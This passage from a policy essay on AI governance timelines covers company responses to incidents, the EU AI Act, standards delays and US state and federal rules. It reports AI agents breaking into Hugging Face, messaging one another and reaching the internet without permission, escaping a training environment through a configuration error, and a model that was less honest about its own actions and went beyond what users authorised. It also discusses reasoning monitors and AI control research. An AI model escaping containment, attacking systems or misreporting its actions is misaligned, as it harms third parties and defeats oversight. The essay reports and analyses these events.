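OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and no model had that designation in July. The company's released products ran with extra instructions, filters and automatic review of risky actions, but the models in these tests did not. OpenAI later repeated the tests in a simulation and found that the standard ChatGPT setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold.

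Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI already had monitors reading models' reasoning in many large training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. The company believes that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had by then used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitors caught this kind of behaviour.

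On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the first large group of changes. Anadolu Agency had reported in July that Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

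On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work within the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedding evaluators would go further than the review in Anthropic's February policy, under which an outsider receives a finished report and has 30 days to comment.

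The table counts days from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection to its own agents.

| Date in 2026 | Days | Change | Status at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | 0 | OpenAI stops research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Done, then lifted case by case |
| 7 August | 18 | OpenAI requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | Required |
| 18 August | 29 | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in training models meant for release | Completed |
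| 18 August | 29 | OpenAI requires monitoring of all training and tests with tools for its most capable models | Required |
| 18 August | 29 | OpenAI isolates research work more strongly | Partly installed |
| 28 August | 39 | OpenAI restarts its largest training run under new requirements | Done, some smaller runs still on hold |
| 31 August | 42 | Anthropic reports pauses in outside tests and riskier training | Done |
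| 12 September | 54 | Anthropic and then OpenAI promise embedded evaluators | Promised |
| 28 September | 70 | OpenAI proposes safety cases for training | Being put into effect |
| 18 November | 121 | OpenAI reports safety cases and training without live internet access | Introduced, by its own account |

The pauses and the monitoring were the quickest changes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Leike thought a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive for a product, but OpenAI accepted the larger overhead in training and testing, where it would not drive away customers.

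Isolating the research systems took longer because engineers had to examine each kind of work and move it to a safer environment. In mid-August, a significant amount of work on Astra had still not been moved. Safety and alignment research also had to wait, although OpenAI moved it first. A pause that gives a company time to install safeguards can therefore also delay the research that later safeguards depend on.

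OpenAI described its new network controls on 18 August, but a second escape on 20 September showed that the isolation was still incomplete. A model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of a command. Dating the adoption of network isolation to 18 August would therefore put it at least a month too early.

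OpenAI's release decisions changed as well. In late September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship, because alignment tests showed that the model was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released the flattering update to GPT-4o despite testers' doubts.

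### Incidents compared with papers

Judging by the dates, companies seem to respond much faster to incidents than to papers. OpenAI proposed safety cases for training 23 months after Buhl and colleagues' paper and 70 days after it learned of the break-in. It also introduced its sycophancy test soon after a public failure, long after the first papers on sycophancy.

But researchers had proposed most of the measures before July. Redwood Research had worked on AI control for years, and Korbak and colleagues had asked developers in 2025 to protect their ability to monitor reasoning. METR had also found that three companies had said in their frameworks that they intended to explore outside oversight. OpenAI could extend its monitoring within a month because it already had working monitors. If the break-in had happened before this research, the company could have paused just as quickly but would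 have had much less to install. The 70 days and the 23 months therefore belong to the same history, and the shorter figure doesn't show that the research was unnecessary.

OpenAI attributes its August changes to both the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It concluded on 7 August that Astra might reach that level, and tightened monitoring of the model as a result. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed work on a model because of cybersecurity concerns. The existing framework would have required safeguards during Astra's development even if no agent had broken into Hugging Face, so nobody can say how much of the response the break-in caused.

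Earlier incidents at OpenAI had much less effect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until about eight weeks later. In early July, the agents' activity caused an internal system to fail. The security team repaired the system and removed the access it knew about. The leaders of that response did not know about the agents' communications or understand their importance, and testing resumed.

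Publicity and harm to another company could explain why OpenAI responded so differently in late July, but they aren't always necessary for a company to act. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI describes a model built for long tasks that failed in unexpected ways during limited internal use. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. The people who saw the problem apparently had the authority to stop the model, whereas in May the warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run.

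Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis of the break-in, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That period excludes the warnings of May and June and all the later changes. Embedded evaluators could check such changes as they happen, provided companies let them see unfinished work and publish their findings.

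The changes may also prove temporary, as Anthropic's promise to pause did. OpenAI has said that its own pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it accepted this without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks, but says the delay was unrelated to any incident. Both statements appear in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December on OpenAI's latest proposal.

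In that proposal, OpenAI returned to the idea behind the first frameworks and asked for thresholds that would apply to all companies. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed a threshold. At the first, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has not settled who would enforce the thresholds. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, more than three years after the first company framework.

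## How long have European standards and law taken?

The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, applies to any developer that offers its models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on models such as GPT and Claude 64 months later, on 2 August 2026.

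Most of the Act's duties depend on how people use an AI system. The Act bans a few uses and regulates others as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and controlling the safety parts of machines. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Most findings from alignment research would fall under this chapter.

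### From proposal to enforcement

| Stage | Dates | Months | How the time was spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | April 2021 to December 2023 | 32 | Parliament and national governments amended the draft and reached a political agreement |
| Formal adoption | December 2023 to August 2024 | 8 | Lawyers finished the text, both institutions voted, and the Act entered into force |
| Preparation | August 2024 to August 2025 | 12 | Companies got ready for the duties, and experts wrote a code of practice |
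| Duties without penalties | August 2025 to August 2026 | 12 | Providers of general-purpose models had to comply, but the Commission could not yet fine them |

The negotiations took half of the 64 months. The Commission's draft covered matters such as facial recognition. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were still working on the text. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), their changes included the chapter on general-purpose models. If the negotiations had taken 18 months, Europe would have had a law sooner but would probably have needed another for the models that now cause the most concern.

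In the last two years, companies and regulators prepared to apply the chapter. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, recalls that supervision was very cooperative before August 2026. The Commission needed the time too. It appointed a panel of 60 scientific experts only in June 2026, and the AI safety unit of its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had about 40 staff that September, The Indian Express reported.

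### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard, written at the Commission's request, that fills in the details of an EU law. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for example, and a standard can specify how to measure accuracy. The Commission gives this work to two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of European countries. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

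After CEN and CENELEC accept a request, the committee's working groups write a draft. National members and other interested parties comment on it in a public enquiry. The national members then formally vote on the revised text, and the two bodies publish it. The Commission then checks whether the standard does what the law requires and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume they comply with the matching parts of the law. A company can meet its duties in another way, but it must then show that it complies. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it can reject a finished standard but cannot write the technical content itself. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers.

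The Commission sent its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the adoption*. That was more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, so standards work and lawmaking overlapped. CEN and CENELEC missed the request's deadline of April 2025, and the Commission issued a new request in June 2025. The new deadline is August 2025 according to the Parliament's researchers, but August 2026 according to slides from the Council of the EU.

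CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. In October 2026, 41 months after the original request, they published the first harmonised standard for the Act, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. They were still developing the rest. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gives April 2027, 47 months after the request, as the expected date for several of them.

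These delays look less unusual compared with the time international standards take. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. National members approve the proposal, experts write a working draft, and a committee comments on it. Members then vote on the draft in a 12-week enquiry and usually again in a final eight-week vote, so drafting and settling disagreements take up most of the three years. The Commission's original deadline allowed 23 months, about a third less than an ISO standard usually takes.

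In *What happened*, Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the number and complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international standards work, so the committee could not simply adapt an ISO text.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. A smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts, and members would skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would save any comments from the enquiry for the next version. A mistake pointed out during the enquiry could therefore remain in the published standard until the committee revised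 it. The two bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned of serious unintended consequences.

### How late standards moved the law

The duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but companies did not have the standards that would show them how to comply. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. It opened a consultation on a draft on 19 May, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

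By then the Commission had proposed postponing the duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025. According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, presented the delay as a way to have "standards, specifications and guidelines" ready first. An agreement in principle followed on 7 May 2026, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

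The Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, by 12 months to 2 August 2028. The last of the high-risk rules will therefore apply 88 months after the Commission proposed the Act.

The postponement had other causes besides the missing standards. Some countries had struggled to appoint authorities to enforce the rules, European leaders feared their companies would become less competitive, and large technology firms had lobbied for looser rules. But the missing standards gave everyone who wanted a postponement a strong practical argument, because a company could hardly be blamed for failing to follow a standard that did not exist.

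European legislators can also work quickly. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to effect, a quarter of the time they spent negotiating the original Act. Its changes were much narrower, and the approaching deadline put pressure on everyone to agree. The same package banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, 11 months after the Commission began investigating X over such images from its chatbot Grok, a case described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

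The Commission is preparing interim guidelines in case the standards are late again. It has made less progress on standards for general-purpose models, which it had not requested by October 2026. If it requested them in January 2027 and the work took another 41 months, the first standard would appear in June 2030.

### The Code of Practice

For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on a voluntary Code of Practice written by independent experts. The AI Office held a public consultation on these models from 30 July to 18 September 2024, which drew more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU published the Code on 10 July 2025, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). That was just over 11 months after the consultation opened, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May, and 23 days before the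 duties began.

The experts could work quickly because they did not have to win a vote among national standards bodies and were writing for a small number of companies, some of which already had safety frameworks to draw on. However, the faster route gives signatories weaker legal protection. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply, but only a harmonised standard gives them the presumption of conformity.

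The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, and three of its measures can be traced to earlier proposals:

- Developers must evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues proposed this in May 2023 in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and also recommended giving outside evaluators access.
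- Developers must send the AI Office a safety framework. Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023.
- Developers must send the AI Office a report on each model, with their reasons for going ahead with it. This resembles the safety case that Buhl and colleagues recommended in October 2024.

| Measure | First proposal or example | Months to the Code, July 2025 | Months to enforcement, August 2026 |
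|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for dangerous capabilities | May 2023 | 26 | 39 |
| Safety framework | September 2023 | 22 | 35 |
| Written reasons for going ahead | October 2024 | 9 | 22 |

All three measures have the same end dates, so the shorter intervals at the bottom do not mean that Europe became faster. The research behind all three had the advantage of appearing during drafting. Shevlane and colleagues published seven months before the political agreement on the Act, which made model evaluations a legal duty from August 2025. Buhl and colleagues published nine months before the Code was finished. A finding from late 2025 would have come too late for both texts and would have to wait for a revision.

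The table also gives little evidence of what caused adoption. The Code's safety frameworks could have come from company practice, from the Seoul promises of May 2024 or from research papers, and probably came from all three. Companies had begun to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities well before the law required it. For them, the Code mainly meant that they now have to document this practice and show it to a regulator.

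### Enforcement so far

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but this must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

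More than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia received requests. Some had to explain how they protect their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. Others had not published the required summary of their training data. Companies can be fined for misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The office asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed since.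 The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

These questions came 109 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had announced its first large group of changes after 29 days. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which had no enforcement powers at the time of the break-in and had to rely on what companies told it. Still, any company that wanted to avoid a second incident had to act long before a regulator asked.

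Whether the Act covers such incidents is also disputed, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but it considers the Act applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Companies may challenge this reading in court. If they won, the Act would not cover much of the risk that safety researchers now worry about, since the most capable models often spend months inside a company before release.

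By late November 2026, the AI Office was known to have enforced the rules on general-purpose models only by requesting information. Virkkunen said that such requests always come first and that formal investigations could follow. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fining developers and removing models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these claims.

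Regulators need access to a model to check it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May 2026 the Commission was still discussing access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. The Commission can now demand access instead of asking for it, but it has not yet shown how quickly it can use that power to test a model independently.

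### Consultation and changing technology

Standards committees have good reasons to take their time. The EU's highest court ruled in James Elliott Construction (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so unelected committee members are writing rules with legal effect. A wide consultation gives people affected by those rules a chance to object.

Review during drafting can also save time later. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all of JTC 21's draft standards for the AI Act. The Commission says that following the work this closely lets it catch flaws that would otherwise lead it to reject a finished standard. It says such rejections used to be common.

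In practice the consultation has been less open than this argument requires, so the delay has so far brought only some of the legitimacy expected from broad consultation. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the standards work. When the group asked which organisations the committee's experts belonged to, the Commission replied that it held no such documents. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

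Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and carry out. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when legislators adopted the AI Act, "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do".

Bengio and colleagues give the example of compute thresholds, which are rules based on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Regulators like such thresholds because a developer can calculate the figure before anyone tests the model. The rule worked reasonably well while developers improved models mainly by training them with more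 computing power.

A common estimate of the operations used in training is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text the model reads. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If the developer lets the model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of 1,000, each answer uses 100 times as much computing power. The model may then solve much harder problems, but its training figure stays at 6 × 10^24.

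The Act has some protection against this. The threshold creates only a presumption, and the European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of what it can do. But that requires evidence of the model's abilities, which takes longer to gather than a count of operations. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, and the Act allows it to change the figure without repeating the full legislative process.

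Legislators who wait for better evidence risk letting society be harmed in the meantime, but those who act early may lock in measures that don't work. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. The European experience suggests that the choice is easier for rules that regulators can revise quickly. A mistaken number in a guideline might last a few months, while a mistake in the Act could remain until the Commission, the Parliament and the national governments agree on a correction.

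## How long have American and British rules taken?

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so its first binding rules for developers of advanced models came from the states. California's law took effect just under two years after a state senator introduced the first bill. The European Union took 64 months to reach enforcement, but California's law imposes far fewer duties and leaves most of the details to the companies.

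### California's second attempt

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the AI bill SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August with support from both parties, which Kohler and Klaus (2024) noted Congress had not managed to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry.

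A group of experts then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies would check what the companies claimed. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on the report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

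The law influenced by the expert report was therefore signed three months after the report appeared and took effect six months after it. This was quick partly because legislators had already been arguing about the subject for 16 months when the report appeared, and partly because they gave up the most contested provisions. The law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain models.

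SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. This count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computing power a model uses while answering. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on the risks of each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

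### What the law took from companies and from research

Most of these duties copy what the leading developers were already doing. The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, acknowledges that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A developer can meet the duty to report on a new model by putting the information in its system card. The practice became a binding duty in California 27 months after Anthropic's first framework.

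Two provisions are closer to alignment research and address problems that AI control researchers also study. Large developers must explain how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Developers must also report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The law cites the expert report but no individual studies, so any connection to a particular finding is a guess.

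No provision requires a specific alignment method. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A finding such as inoculation prompting can therefore gain legal force in California only if a developer writes it into its own framework.

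Even then, the legal force may not last. A developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, and SB 53 would generally allow a company to drop such a promise from its required framework. The law makes it harder to ignore a promise quietly, since the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of the large developers.

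### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026, after the duties had begun, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents, had not released its official reporting system and was offering contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

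The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that term covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. In September, Newsom asked for advice on extending the reporting duty to loss-of-control events.

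Checking compliance is a bigger problem. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the law has no systematic way to do this. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. The cybersecurity company ObjectSecurity says that from 2027 the state must publish anonymised yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, which will give outsiders their first official figures.

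After a year, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reviewed SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. They treat the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma because the information it produces can guide later rules. But they write that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The parts of the law that rely on trust came into force in January 2026, but much of the verification is still missing.

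### Audits from 2028

Two other states followed California's example. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared that law with New York's RAISE Act while the New York bill was still awaiting a decision. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so developers had about a year to prepare, compared with three months in California.

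Illinois' SB 315 includes an audit requirement, which California dropped, but it takes effect only in 2028. That will be at least 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53 and more than four years after Anthropic published its first framework.

California returned to audits on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. From 1 January 2029, 27 months after the signing, only registered auditors may check whether an AI company complies with state law. Auditors can also apply to become independent verification organisations, which must have proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Courts can take such an audit into account, which may help the audited company if it is sued.

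The interval may shrink, because on 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the work forward by about a year. They now have until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Part of the delay is useful because AI auditing is a new profession and its independence is doubtful. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, acknowledged in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. AB 1405 forbids auditors to assess their own earlier work or to have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client.

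On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors and order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

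### How a federal agency makes a rule

SB 53 could take effect 94 days after its signature because the legislature wrote the duties into the law itself. Congress often leaves such details to an agency, which must then go through rulemaking. The best measurements of how long this takes come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers 58 important standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010.

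| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | OSHA consults employers and workers, visits workplaces, assesses risks and costs, and sends a draft to the White House budget office | About 54 months on average |
| Proposal to final rule | OSHA publishes the proposal, takes comments, holds hearings, revises the text and submits it for another review | 39 months on average |
| Litigation | People or companies harmed by the rule have 60 days to ask a court to review it | Varies |

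The two stages before litigation averaged seven years and nine months. The fastest standard took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. On average, more than half of that time passed before the public saw a proposal, so a shorter comment period would have saved little. Designing a single industry survey and getting it approved took at least a year.

Court rulings can add years to the process. After two rulings against its first standards for benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent one. The fastest of the 58 standards, an update of exposure limits, was later struck down in full by a court or Congress. OSHA also spent more than eight years on an ergonomics rule, which Congress then cancelled.

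The measured delay depends on the starting point here too. GAO dated the start of OSHA's work on a standard for silica dust, which causes lung disease, to 1997. Michael Silverstein, a former head of Washington state's workplace safety programme, told the Senate that OSHA had started in 1974, in testimony arguing for faster rules (Silverstein, 2012). OSHA was still working on the standard when he testified in April 2012, so the delay was already 15 years by GAO's count and 38 by his.

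OSHA's timelines probably overstate how long AI rules would take. OSHA regulates nearly every industry and must show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each one it affects, while a rule for frontier models would apply to a few rich companies. Other agencies are also faster. Claims Journal (2012) reported that OSHA takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department. If both comparisons refer to OSHA's 93-month average, they imply about 62 months for the EPA and at most about 46 for the Transportation Department.

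In other respects the comparison understates how long an AI rule would take. OSHA already had a statute, staff and decades of research on many of the hazards it dealt with. GAO counted only from when the agency announced its work, which leaves out the time researchers took to identify the danger and Congress took to act. A federal AI rule would need both of those steps first, and the models might change several times while the regulator wrote it.

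Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the standards, and these took 55 months on average. The overall average was 93 months, so the other 49 must have averaged about 100. Congress also exempted OSHA from certain steps for at least three of the nine, which accounts for some of the difference. If Congress passed an AI law in June 2027 and an agency then took 55 months, the final rule would appear in January 2032.

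Emergency powers have been of limited use. OSHA can issue a temporary standard without the usual procedure, but it had not done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence too hard to gather.

### Guidance from NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, can work faster because its guidance is not binding. It usually asks the public for information, holds workshops, publishes drafts and revises them after comments. In January 2021, Congress passed a law requiring NIST to develop an AI Risk Management Framework. NIST asked for information that July, published two drafts in 2022 and released the framework in January 2023. That was 18 months after the first request and 24 months after the law, and the 24 months are about a quarter of OSHA's average.

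Companies can ignore NIST's framework, but legislators and courts can give such guidance more weight. Developers covered by SB 53 must describe how they incorporate national standards into their own frameworks. Under SB 813, auditors may reuse work done under NIST's framework if it meets substantially similar requirements. A research finding that NIST adopts could therefore affect audits years before a federal agency makes it compulsory.

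### Washington after the November elections

Federal testing of new models is voluntary. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with developers to evaluate models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. In May 2026, National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that the administration was considering whether to require developers to get government clearance before releasing certain models.

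The administration has put more effort into stopping state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws that they considered burdensome. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) recorded the reply of Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, that an executive order "can't block states". The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify such laws, but its review was still stalled in May, so rules that would loosen regulation can evidently run late too.

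On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the meeting, held three weeks after California passed its laws on auditors, as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight. A company could announce an audit under the accord much sooner than under Illinois' law, but nobody could enforce that promise.

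*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections changed the balance in Congress, with Democrats winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so an AI bill that every Democrat supported would still need four Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which is 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives than the Democrats have.

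The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June 2026. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because the bill itself grants this power, it might avoid years of rulemaking. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the secretary would first have to find that such a risk exists. OSHA's experience suggests that evidence of an emergency can be hard to gather.

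Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting the bill and may proceed without him. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. By contrast, a bipartisan House proposal in June would have let the federal government override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The Senate had earlier rejected a broad ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1.

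Wiblin, who wants much stronger rules, thinks Congress can still achieve something while Trump is likely to veto them. It could attach measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill, or question company staff under oath. Hearings need no presidential signature, and although they would not require companies to adopt any safety finding, they could reveal which findings companies already use.

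### The dispute over binding rules

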